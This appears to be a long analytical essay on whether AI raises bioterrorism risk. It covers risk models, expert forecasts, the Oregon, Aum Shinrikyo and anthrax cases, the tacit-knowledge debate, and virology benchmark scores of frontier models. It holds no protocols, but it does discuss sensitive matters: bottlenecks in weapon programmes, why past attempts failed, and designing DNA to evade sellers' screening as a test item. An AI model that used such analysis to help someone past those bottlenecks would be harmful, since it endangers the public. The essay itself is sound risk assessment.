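A perfect planning assistant only doubles the risk here, because half of the attackers could already plan well enough. An AI can at most make success at a stage certain, so the most it can multiply the risk by is one divided by the current chance of success at that stage. That is twofold for a stage that people complete half the time and 500-fold for one that they complete once in 500 attempts. An evaluation of how well a model writes attack plans therefore measures an ability that may hardly affect the total risk. Even partial help with the hardest stage could greatly increase it.

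Anterola and colleagues similarly define risk as the yearly number of attacks, times the probability of completing every stage, times the harm from each success. They are somewhat reassured that biological attacks, unlike cyberattacks, have physical stages that AI affects less. But they think this will last only while those stages stay physical or depend on tacit knowledge, and they expect laboratory automation and design tools to turn some physical obstacles into informational ones.

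Multiplying the population's average chance of success at each stage gives too low a combined chance. Someone who manages the hardest laboratory work is probably unusually competent or persistent, and so more likely than average to manage the rest. The figure for each stage should therefore be the chance of success among people who have completed the earlier ones.

### Righetti's estimates

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) replaces invented numbers with estimates from past cases, interviews and forecasts. Its model covers one scenario, in which up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, release a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The model multiplies six factors: the number of people with the education and money to attempt it, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share of those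 who could manage the practical side without getting caught, the share who would try, the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti then imagined a future AI that passes two tests. In a controlled trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can make a known virus by ten percentage points, and it lets such people write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. The estimates assume no new safeguards.

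| | Biologists with a laboratory PhD | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work, without AI | 20% | 1% | about 0.1% |
| Could do it with the imagined AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try each year, per million, without AI | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Would try each year, per million, with the AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

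The number of people who could engineer a virus and manage the practical side rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. The death figures are averages over many possible years, in nearly all of which nobody dies this way. The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the probability only sevenfold, mainly because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. The sevenfold increase also assumes that more people would try once they knew that an AI improved their chances. Without that assumption, the table's figures give a four- to fivefold increase.

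Changing one factor alone has a smaller effect. Raising only the graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. An AI that also helped to discover more dangerous viruses would raise the annual probability only slightly, to 1.3%, but would raise expected deaths to about 50,000 because the epidemics would be worse. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, reviewed the model and gave slightly lower figures. Their median estimate of the annual probability rose from 0.1% to 0.6% with the imagined AI.

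Amodei thinks that skilled people are less likely than others to want mass murder, while Righetti assumes that biologists are ten times as likely as other graduates to attempt it, because they are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed. Righetti cites the anthrax researcher whom the FBI suspected of sending the 2001 anthrax letters. In Righetti's figures, 150,000 biologists account for about three-quarters of attempts by capable people today, but only about a fifth once the AI exists. If Amodei is right, today's risk is lower than Righetti thinks, but AI increases it by a larger factor. Attempts by either group have been too rare to settle the disagreement.

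Righetti also addresses the best objection Amodei raises to his own argument, that would-be killers lack the patience for months of careful work. From past plots and a survey of forecasters, Righetti estimates that of the people who put in one month of effort, about a third would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. The estimate is rough, because most of the plots involved guns or bombs and Righetti checked the pattern against figures for dieters and gym members. Forecasters expected graduates without AI to succeed mainly after six months or more, by which time most would have given up. An AI that helped only the persistent would reach few people, so to change the total much, it would have to bring results within three to six months.

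### Which inputs nobody knows

The number of people with access is the easiest input to estimate. The share who would try is probably the hardest. Righetti's different methods give very different answers:

- Past attempts to get such weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts per million people per year.
- A comparison with plots against American presidents suggests about 0.1.
- Counting people with relevant extreme beliefs, and assuming that they turn violent as often as other extremists, gives between 0.00002 and 0.01.
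- Forecasters' answers for science graduates ran from about 0.01 up to 100, though Righetti suspects that some of them misread the question.

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of five million. Public records miss plots that failed early or that the police kept quiet. For the poison ricin, Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, but some specialists believed that more than ten people there form the intention to use it as a weapon every year.

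The invented example used one attempt per million people, which is at the high end. With Righetti's rate of 0.03 per million for graduates and everything else unchanged, the probability of a success within 20 years with the better AI falls from 64% to about 3%. The assumption about motive is therefore the first thing to check, whether the result seems alarming or reassuring.

Laboratory ability is also uncertain by orders of magnitude. Some of Righetti's interviewees thought that even a biology PhD would struggle outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources and courses. Trials with novices have begun to reduce this uncertainty. No experiment can measure how many people want to start an epidemic, though Righetti thinks government agencies with private information may be able to narrow the range.

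*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) describes extrapolating the risk from the sizes of past attacks, which avoids separate estimates of motive and ability. It estimates that an attack killing ten times as many people is about a third as likely. Each tenfold step in size therefore adds about three times as many expected deaths as the one before, so most of the total comes from attacks far larger than any that have happened. The extrapolation also assumes that future attackers will have roughly the same abilities as past ones, but in this threat model AI makes them more capable.

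### Lone actors, skilled groups and states

There are far more potential lone attackers than skilled groups or states with weapons programmes, but each is much less likely to succeed. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) examined whether the number of actors or their chance of success matters more. In their model, an actor has to pass through a chain of independent steps from intention to release. Actors' power follows a power law, so there are a great many weak actors and very few strong ones. The chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for weak actors to near certainty for strong ones.

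Sandberg and Nelson found that a powerful actor is probably behind any attack that does occur, even though weak actors are far more numerous. If an attack requires fewer steps, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

Suppose a million weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing each step, and ten strong actors each have a 90% chance. With seven steps, the expected number of successes is 0.1 among the weak actors and 4.8 among the strong ones. With four steps, the strong actors' total rises only to 6.6, but the weak actors' rises to 100. Each step removed multiplies the weak actors' expected successes by ten and the strong actors' by about 1.1.

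AI could in effect shorten the chain by making steps easier, though easing a step helps an attacker less than removing it. If an AI doubled the weak actors' chances at four of the seven steps, from 10% to 20%, their expected successes would rise sixteenfold to 1.6. That is slightly more than if one step were removed, but still less than the strong actors' 4.8. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) uses this reasoning to assess ESM3, a biological design tool for proteins, and concludes that the tool could make four of seven steps easier. It reaches this conclusion by matching the tool's abilities to the steps, so it does not show how much easier any step would be, or for whom.

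If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on each actor. Montague (2023) says Sandberg and Nelson's 2020 paper found that disgruntled students and amateur biologists together already make up most of the danger. That goes further than their abstract, in which weak actors overtake strong ones only as the number of steps falls. But Montague also notes, as Sandberg and Nelson had accepted, that one step much harder than the others could overturn a conclusion about which actors to fear most. If physical laboratory work is that step, an AI that makes all the others easy would not make most lone attackers more able to build a weapon.

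When a weapon requires a long chain of steps, the model supports paying more attention to states and organised groups than discussions of individual misuse usually do. Nelson has since made that case directly in an article with Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which Mauroni quotes in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. They welcome AI companies' preparations for pandemics, but they call the field "overly focused" on a lone terrorist with a virus and say that this leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able today, so AI could add more to their ability.

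### What forecasters expect

Another way to estimate the risk is to ask experts for an overall probability, though earlier surveys give reason to treat such estimates with caution. According to Righetti, experts surveyed in 2005 for the American senator Richard Lugar put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50%. By 2010, truck bombs in Iraq had released chlorine, but no biological or nuclear attack had killed large numbers of people.

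The largest survey on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). In it, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They gave separate estimates for different assumptions about what AI could do and how governments and companies had responded. Of the experts, 78% had a doctorate and 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

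| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and checks on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last row combines safeguards by AI companies and DNA sellers. The companies would keep their leading models proprietary and protect them against attempts to get around their refusals, and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts thought this combination would remove nearly all of the additional risk. Their estimate assumes that the measures are in place and work. An open-weight model as capable as the leading ones would break that assumption, because the leading models would no longer all be proprietary.

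Most participants did not expect an AI to match the top virologists on SecureBio's test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute checked with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecasts then implied that the risk for 2028 had risen fivefold to 1.5%. But the experts may have treated a high test score as a sign of a more dangerous world in general, including AIs that could also guide beginners through the physical work.

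A later survey suggests that forecasters did not raise their estimate to 1.5% after o3's result was known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after that result. The panel's median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. This figure is not exactly comparable with the earlier 0.3%, because the panel was different and the definition also included outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. A quarter of the panel gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more.

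The same panel predicted the result of a controlled trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI. Their median forecast was that 27% would complete the core tasks with AI and 12% without. In fact, 5.2% did so with AI and 6.6% without. The virologists were furthest off, with forecasts of 40% and 30%, while the superforecasters came closest, with 16% and 8%. The panel had underestimated how well AI would do on a written test, but overestimated how well it would help novices in the laboratory. Both errors fit the view that answering questions about an experiment and guiding a beginner through it are different abilities.

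Three months later, 65 members of the panel answered again, knowing the trial's result. Their median risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. A result so far from their forecasts may have changed their estimates so little because the risk of an outbreak depends on many things besides a novice's laboratory skill, and Parry and colleagues counted laboratory accidents as human-caused. When the panel imagined a repeat in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median risk was 0.7%, roughly double the original 0.3%.

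For repeats of the trial with newer models, the panel expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These predictions could be too low, because AI has improved very quickly since the models in the 2025 trial, and forecasters had already expected AI's progress on the virology test to come years later than it did. The surveys all record what informed people believe rather than measuring the risk itself, and those people share much of the same limited evidence.

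### Is the motive too rare?

Critics of the threat model argue that hardly anyone wants a pandemic. Most terrorists want attention, political concessions or revenge on particular people, and a contagious disease would also kill their supporters and families. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. jefftk writes in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* that the deadliest biological attack by a small group killed five people. If many people wanted to kill far more people than that, one might expect more attempts.

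jefftk replies that past attacks are a poor guide, because easier technology will expand the range of people who try. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* similarly attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits and holds that large numbers of people would be motivated if the means were widely available. Righetti gives a reason why motive might depend on ability: a year's work for a 1% chance of success is less tempting than three months' work for a 20% chance. In that case, the second and third factors of the simple model rise together, and an AI that improves ability has a larger effect than the multiplication suggests.

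The reply is plausible but hard to test, since it treats the absence of attempts as evidence that people lack means rather than motive. People had similar fears about amateur biology long before chatbots. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) lists as a "myth" the idea that do-it-yourself biology would equip bioterrorists, and cites a 2008 article that imagined almost anyone of average intelligence creating new organisms in a garage. The means became cheaper, but no wave of attackers followed. That is some evidence against there being many people who have the motive and lack only the means, though not much if the skill remained out of reach.

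Lone attackers may also be less restrained than organisations, because they have no followers to lose and fewer people they want to spare. A few ideologies, such as those of doomsday cults, welcome mass death. Even so, nearly all of Righetti's interviewees thought the motive exceptionally rare, and several who still took it seriously saw attempts as "once-in-a-generation" events. One attempt in a generation would still be cause for concern if a single success could kill millions, but it is far fewer than the hundred attempts a year in the invented example.

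### Would attackers choose something simpler?

Someone who wants to kill many people can use a gun, a vehicle or a bomb, which are quicker and more reliable than a biological weapon. Lone attackers typically choose simpler plots, according to research that Righetti cites. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* adds that AI makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier too. If every option becomes easier, an attacker has little new reason to switch to biological weapons, and AI "doesn't yet significantly change the calculus".

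This applies well to someone who wants to kill dozens of people. It applies less to someone who wants to kill millions, because a bomb can't spread from person to person as a pathogen can. AI might also help more with biological weapons than with bombs. A person who can already build a bomb gains little from a tutor, but lack of expertise is a much larger part of what prevents that person from making a biological weapon. Second Thoughts itself says the balance could change if robotics and automated laboratories reduced the skill required, or if economic upheaval left more people angry enough to consider such an attack.

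Novelty may attract some attackers and deter others. Righetti points out that al-Qaeda's leaders first doubted the plan for the attacks of 11 September 2001 because of its scale and complexity, but later carried it out. Attackers may expect more publicity from a new weapon than from a familiar one, and one widely covered attempt could inspire several more. But al-Qaeda had money, trained people and years to prepare, so the example is better evidence about organised groups than about an individual using a chatbot.

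## What individuals and small groups managed before AI

Estimates of how many people could make a mass-casualty weapon rely heavily on a few past attempts. The most cited are the food poisonings by a religious commune in Oregon in 1984, the weapons programmes of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s, and the anthrax letters in the United States in 2001. None of the attackers had AI, so these cases are evidence about the limits on what individuals and small groups could do without it.

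### The Oregon commune

In 1981, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh bought a large ranch in Wasco County, Oregon. They soon clashed with their neighbours over land use, and they believed the county elections of November 1984 would affect whether they could keep building. Some of them planned to make people in the main town, The Dalles, too ill to vote. They tested the plan that September and October by contaminating restaurant salad bars with salmonella.

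In *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination*, Török, Tauxe and colleagues counted 751 people who fell ill in and around a town of 10,500. At least 45 went to hospital and nobody died. It was the largest outbreak of foodborne disease reported to the federal Centers for Disease Control that year.

The commune had its own medical clinic with a laboratory, and the work needed little money and only simple skills. The attackers wanted to make people ill rather than kill them. They partly succeeded, although their first attempts disappointed them and the outbreak ended four weeks before the vote. Two members pleaded guilty in 1986 and received prison sentences. The case is good evidence that a small group with modest means can make hundreds of people ill, but not that it could carry out a mass killing, which would take a more dangerous agent and different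 skills.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a vast scale and could pay for it. It grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the 1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse and later decided that the cult should hasten it. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) cites Japanese government estimates that the cult had about $1 billion in assets. The cult's science ministry reportedly had more than 300 members. Its recruits included physicists, a heart specialist and an organic chemist who is said to have joined because the cult had better research facilities than his university.

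Little was known about the biological work of the cult Aum Shinrikyo until Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and his colleagues interviewed members, some of them on death row, for a 2011 report. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on that report. The head of the biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

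In 1990, the cult sprayed what it hoped was botulinum toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. No one seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities did not notice. In 1993, it released what it hoped was lethal anthrax in a residential neighbourhood. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Several cult members accidentally breathed in the material and were not harmed.

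Bleek thinks the programme had so many faults that fixing any one would not have been enough. The cult probably never had a harmful form of either agent, and its production and spraying were crude. Much of this was carelessness, since the cult went ahead without good evidence that its material worked. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) adds that leaders exaggerated their projects' progress to please Asahara. The police were lax in pursuing the cult but still disrupted its work several times. In 1990, after the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

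Aum's chemical programme got further. The group made the nerve agent sarin and used it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *Other Violent Incidents*, counts eight dead and about 140 injured in Matsumoto, and 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured in Tokyo, one death fewer than Amodei's count. The 5,800 are people who received compensation, so they probably include many with minor injuries.

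Even these attacks fell far short of what the cult wanted. It had nearly completed a plant to produce sarin, but the Senate investigators found that it attacked the subway because its members in the armed forces had warned it of a coming police raid.

Danzig explains the difference between the two programmes by saying that a properly trained chemist can "follow the recipe", whereas biology requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". Aum had a trained chemist, but its chief biologist had specialised in viruses and had little practice with bacteria. If Danzig is right, written instructions are more useful in chemistry than in biology. The same might be true of an AI's instructions, though only for a user with some chemical training.

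### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. According to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), five people died and 17 others fell ill. Ten thousand more took antibiotics as a precaution, and two large mail centres closed for more than two years.

The department concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army institute, had acted alone. Ivins had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years, and the department considered him one of very few researchers in the country able to make such pure material. He already had the bacteria and a government laboratory, so he hardly needed money. The department theorised that he wanted to rescue his vaccine programme, which was close to failure.

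Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case. Investigators had earlier suspected another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom they later cleared. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reported a review's finding that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The Department of Justice replied that its conclusion had always rested on the whole investigation.

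The sender may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible. Some letters told the reader to take penicillin and others announced that they contained anthrax, which gave people a chance to get treatment. If Ivins was the sender, the case shows that a single expert can kill with a biological weapon, and he was an exception to Amodei's rule that people with the skill seldom have the motive. An outsider would have lacked his skill and access, so the case does not show that an outsider could do the same.

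### One person with an AI, compared with Aum

The person in the threat model has far fewer resources than Aum had and far less training than Ivins had. The table's figure for Aum's spending is an estimate from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*.

| | Aum's biological programme | The anthrax letters, if Ivins sent them | The threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About a dozen leaders, with many helpers | One | One, or a handful |
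| Training | Virology and medicine | More than 20 years with anthrax | Little, or a degree in another science |
| Money | About $10 million over six years | His employer's laboratory | Private means |
| Source of expertise | Recruits and publications | His own career | An AI |
| Deaths | None | Five | Unknown |

An AI might have solved some of Aum's problems, so the cult's failure does not prove that a person with an AI would fail too. It could have told the cult's virologist what he did not know about bacteria, and it might have exaggerated progress less than Asahara's followers, who had reason to do so. But it could not have done the physical work or kept the equipment clean, and it might not have helped much, because the cult ignored evidence that its material did not work.

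A lone attacker has no leader to please and no accomplices who might talk, and may attract less attention than a cult with thousands of members. But one person has to do all the work that Aum could divide among specialists and helpers, and has much less money to spend on mistakes.

Aum returned to biological weapons several times after failing, which is some evidence against the objection that would-be killers lack patience. But a cult can keep people working on a project that, by Righetti's estimate, most of them would abandon on their own.

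### Why documents and materials were not enough

Danzig's remark about bacteria reflects a wider argument about tacit knowledge. In the article *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued that even a state with the necessary information and expertise may fail to produce a weapon. For her later book, she interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan. She estimates that the Soviet Union spent $35 billion over 60 years and achieved much less than that sum would suggest. Iraq worked for 20 years and ended up with ineffective bombs.

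Her clearest example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff were professionals with state funding, but they could not produce the weapon until some of the designers came to work alongside them. Reaching production took five years, largely because the staff had to adapt the instructions to local equipment and conditions, and the result still differed from the original.

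In a later article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains why instructions are not enough. Scientists are unaware of some of the habits that matter to an experiment, and they pass these on by working side by side. A team also develops knowledge that no single member fully has, and much of it disappears when the team breaks up. Both kinds of knowledge are harder to develop and pass on in secret programmes, which restrict contact between people to avoid detection.

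She argues that an AI's advice is just another set of instructions. A user without training cannot tell whether it is right, and even correct advice does not give them the skill to carry it out. She also objects to studies that look only at designing an agent, because an agent is not yet a weapon, and each later stage requires different skills and can ruin earlier work.

Kathleen Vogel, her closest collaborator, had criticised simple accounts of the threat in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013). In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015), the physician Adalja credits Vogel's book with identifying the need for tacit knowledge. Adalja also recalls that an American commission warned in 2008 of an attack by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon; no biological attack with mass casualties followed.

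More recently, Vogel wrote in *AI and bio threat assessments* that AI could become a concern for the development of biological weapons, but that this possibility "remains distant". She also warned that AI would be poor at judging other people's weapons programmes, because it works with recorded data and cannot assess the tacit knowledge involved.

State programmes are an imperfect guide to what a terrorist could do, because armies want weapons that they can store, transport and rely on, while a terrorist may be satisfied with something much cruder. Lynn Eden, discussing Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), notes that the Soviet programme produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria despite its inefficiency. Missing know-how can therefore delay a programme for years without stopping it. Eden also asks whether the book's argument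 will hold for newer tools such as CRISPR, a gene-editing method that appeared as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was finishing the book.

### SecureBio's reply

SecureBio, whose virology test o3 passed in 2025, thinks that people take too much comfort from this argument. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October essay drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, object that writers use "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a problem that no manual describes. Treating all this as one barrier makes it look higher than it is. They instead order the skills by how long it takes to learn them:

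| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a barrier for novices, but argue that an attacker may not need it. In their view, the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so those skills matter most for security. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022, that 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, a competition in engineering living things, and that teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. They also say that training materials are easy to find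 and that many procedures tolerate mistakes.

This is good evidence that ordinary people can learn basic laboratory skills. But most students learn them from teachers, in working laboratories, using procedures that others have already tested. Olvera similarly argues in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for Second Thoughts, that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship. More importantly, the two sides disagree about whether basic skills are enough to make a weapon, and the number of people who have those skills does not show that they are.

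The fourth row of the table, on adapting instructions to a new site, may matter most. Such adapting held up the professionals at Stepnogorsk, and someone in a makeshift laboratory would probably have to do some of it too. SecureBio estimates that this skill takes months to years to learn, so its argument depends on whether the simplest path avoids the problem or an AI can help a beginner through it.

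### What would settle the dispute

Both sides agree that expert judgement takes years to acquire. To show that an attacker can manage without it, SecureBio would need evidence that people with only the quickly learned skills can complete all the laboratory work. They would have to do so with harmless substitutes, and without a teacher or a well-run laboratory. Success at separate tasks would be weaker evidence. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that much of the difficulty lies in making the stages work together. So far there is little such evidence. In the 2025 wet-lab trial, few novices completed even the core tasks, with or without AI.

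Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would need to show that past programmes failed because they lacked skills that take a long time to learn, and not because of carelessness, bad management or interruptions. Aum's failure had too many causes to settle this. She would also need evidence that beginners who practise for months with a good AI still get stuck where earlier programmes did, and that a crude weapon requires the same skills as a military one.

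She proposes observing scientists who use AI in their experiments, to see which problems it solves and where it fails. This would help show whether AI can replace some of the help that colleagues give one another. It would reveal less about novices, since scientists already have many of the skills in dispute.

### What a handful of cases can prove

Aum's failure shows that money, science graduates and access to publications are not always enough to make a biological weapon, and the anthrax letters show that small-scale biological attacks can kill. But a few cases cannot provide a reliable success rate. If three groups each had a one-in-five chance of causing mass deaths, all three would fail about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Three failures are therefore compatible with a chance close to zero, but also with one as alarming as one in five.

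The cases also differ from the threat that worries Amodei most. Of the three, only Aum clearly wanted mass death. Neither anthrax nor botulinum toxin normally spreads from person to person, and none of the attackers tried to start an epidemic. The attacks also predate chatbots, which people have since used in real plots.

According to Second Thoughts, the anthrax letters have been the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. Such attacks may be rare as much from lack of motive as from the difficulty of the work, since an attacker cannot control when or where a virus spreads, and vaccinating supporters in advance could reveal the plan.

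Other attempts have gone unnoticed. Aum's 1990 releases caused no known illness, and they might have stayed secret if the sarin attacks had not led the police to the cult. A lone attacker who failed in the same way and then gave up would leave little trace.

Even a successful attack can look natural. According to Török and colleagues, health officials in The Dalles considered sabotage early on but rejected it because they saw no motive, nobody had claimed responsibility, they knew of no similar attack, and they expected a saboteur to strike once rather than repeatedly. Investigators took more than a year to gather enough evidence to link the outbreak to the commune, which had collapsed by then. In 2001, doctors at first mistook some of the anthrax infections for spider bites or other minor complaints.

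If some failed attempts are unknown, people try more often and succeed less often than the record suggests. That is only partly reassuring, because an AI would be most likely to help people who failed for lack of skill. If some successful attacks are unknown, then small attacks, at least, are easier than they seem. An attack that killed thousands would almost certainly be noticed, though investigators might mistake it for a natural epidemic.

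## What tests of scientific knowledge show

Whether an AI could fill a gap in someone's training, such as that of Aum's chief biologist, depends first on its scientific knowledge. The cheapest way to test that knowledge is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators give to different models and mark in the same way. A dangerous-capability benchmark covers knowledge that could help someone do serious harm. The model answers alone, so its score does not show what an untrained person would achieve with its help.

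### How specialists build the exam

The best-known benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. Each one describes a laboratory experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks models' scores, the test targets knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work but is hard to find online, including some tacit knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives one model's results, says the test excludes explicitly hazardous material. The test's questions are about dual-use methods rather than weapons.

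A score is hard to interpret unless human experts have taken the same test. In the VCT, virologists answered questions in their own specialities and got 22.1% right on average. Guessing would probably produce a much lower score, because OpenAI describes its version of the test as "multi-select", meaning that several answers to a question can be correct. If a question had five true-or-false statements, someone guessing would get all five right only once in 32 attempts on average.

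Other evaluators define an expert more loosely. The British government's AI Security Institute compared models with people who had doctorates in biology or chemistry and with professionals it considered equivalent, such as those with at least four years in biosecurity policy. In the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, these experts scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions. A policy specialist may never have run the relevant experiments, so "better than experts" can be less impressive than it sounds. Experts and models also do not always answer the same questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also covers a newer test on human pathogens, in which each expert answered only a subset of questions matched to their speciality, while the model answered them all.

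Evaluators keep some questions secret for two reasons. Developers train models on much of the public internet, so a model may have seen a published question with its answer and be able to repeat the answer without understanding it. A collection of specialists' questions about dangerous experiments could also teach an attacker something.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics and asked its model to predict which hypotheses each experiment would support. The results were not yet public, so the model could not have memorised the answers. OpenAI also had two leading pandemic scientists try to draw dangerous ideas out of a version of the model without safeguards, and it withheld the details because publishing them might point people towards harmful discoveries. This secrecy is reasonable, but it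 prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions were good or the marking was fair.

Developers often test versions of a model that they have not trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals lower the scores. The results therefore show roughly what an attacker could get if the safeguards failed, or from an equally capable open-weight model with its safeguards removed, rather than what an ordinary user of a public chatbot gets.

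### From o3 to the models of late 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists tested on questions in their own fields. Each virologist answered the same questions as o3, which made the comparison fairer than one between a model's overall score and an average of experts. But o3 only had to diagnose problems that someone else had already described in writing. A beginner asking o3 for help might not notice the important detail, or might describe it wrongly.

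Later models have scored higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026), which describes the abilities and risks of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives results for four automated tests related to known biological weapons. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable, the public version, has stricter safeguards on biology.

| Test | Result that Anthropic considers notable | Mythos 5.1 |
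|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1%, the experts' average | 58% |
| Long virology task 1 | Above 80% | 81% |
| Long virology task 2 | Above 80% | 87% |
| DNA design | All criteria met for 10 of 10 viruses | 1 of 10 |

The two long tasks require the model to plan a complex piece of virology from beginning to end, which is closer to real work than answering separate questions. The DNA test measures whether a model can design working pieces of DNA that would also get past DNA sellers' checks on orders. The low score on this test is not very reassuring, and Anthropic plans to drop the test because the automatic marking can reject a valid design and accept one that would not produce a working virus.

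Small differences between VCT scores mean little. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Companies may also be using different sets of questions. TakeOverBench lists 322 questions, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* lists 279 in the full set and used only the 107 that need no image. A lead of about 36 percentage points over the experts is much too large for these differences to explain.

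SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the three weeks before OpenAI released it on 17 November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable in biology but reports "mixed changes relative to earlier models". Two pandemic scientists found it weak at inventing new biological threats. This weakness matters less for a lone attacker, who would more likely copy a known weapon than invent one.

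Sequitur Research also tested the same model in a simulation of several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further instructions. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying. The simulation tested much more than the ability to answer questions, but it assumed an advanced and well-equipped facility, which the person in the threat model would not have.

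The AI Security Institute, which has the advantage of not selling models, found in December 2025 that the best models scored up to 60% higher than its expert baseline on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology. If the 60% is relative to the experts' score, the best models would have answered about 61% of the biology questions correctly, against the experts' 38%. They were also up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. In late 2024, models began to write experimental procedures that experts judged accurate, and the Institute reports that these have since proved feasible in a laboratory. The figures are a year old, and models have improved a great deal since.

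### Chemistry

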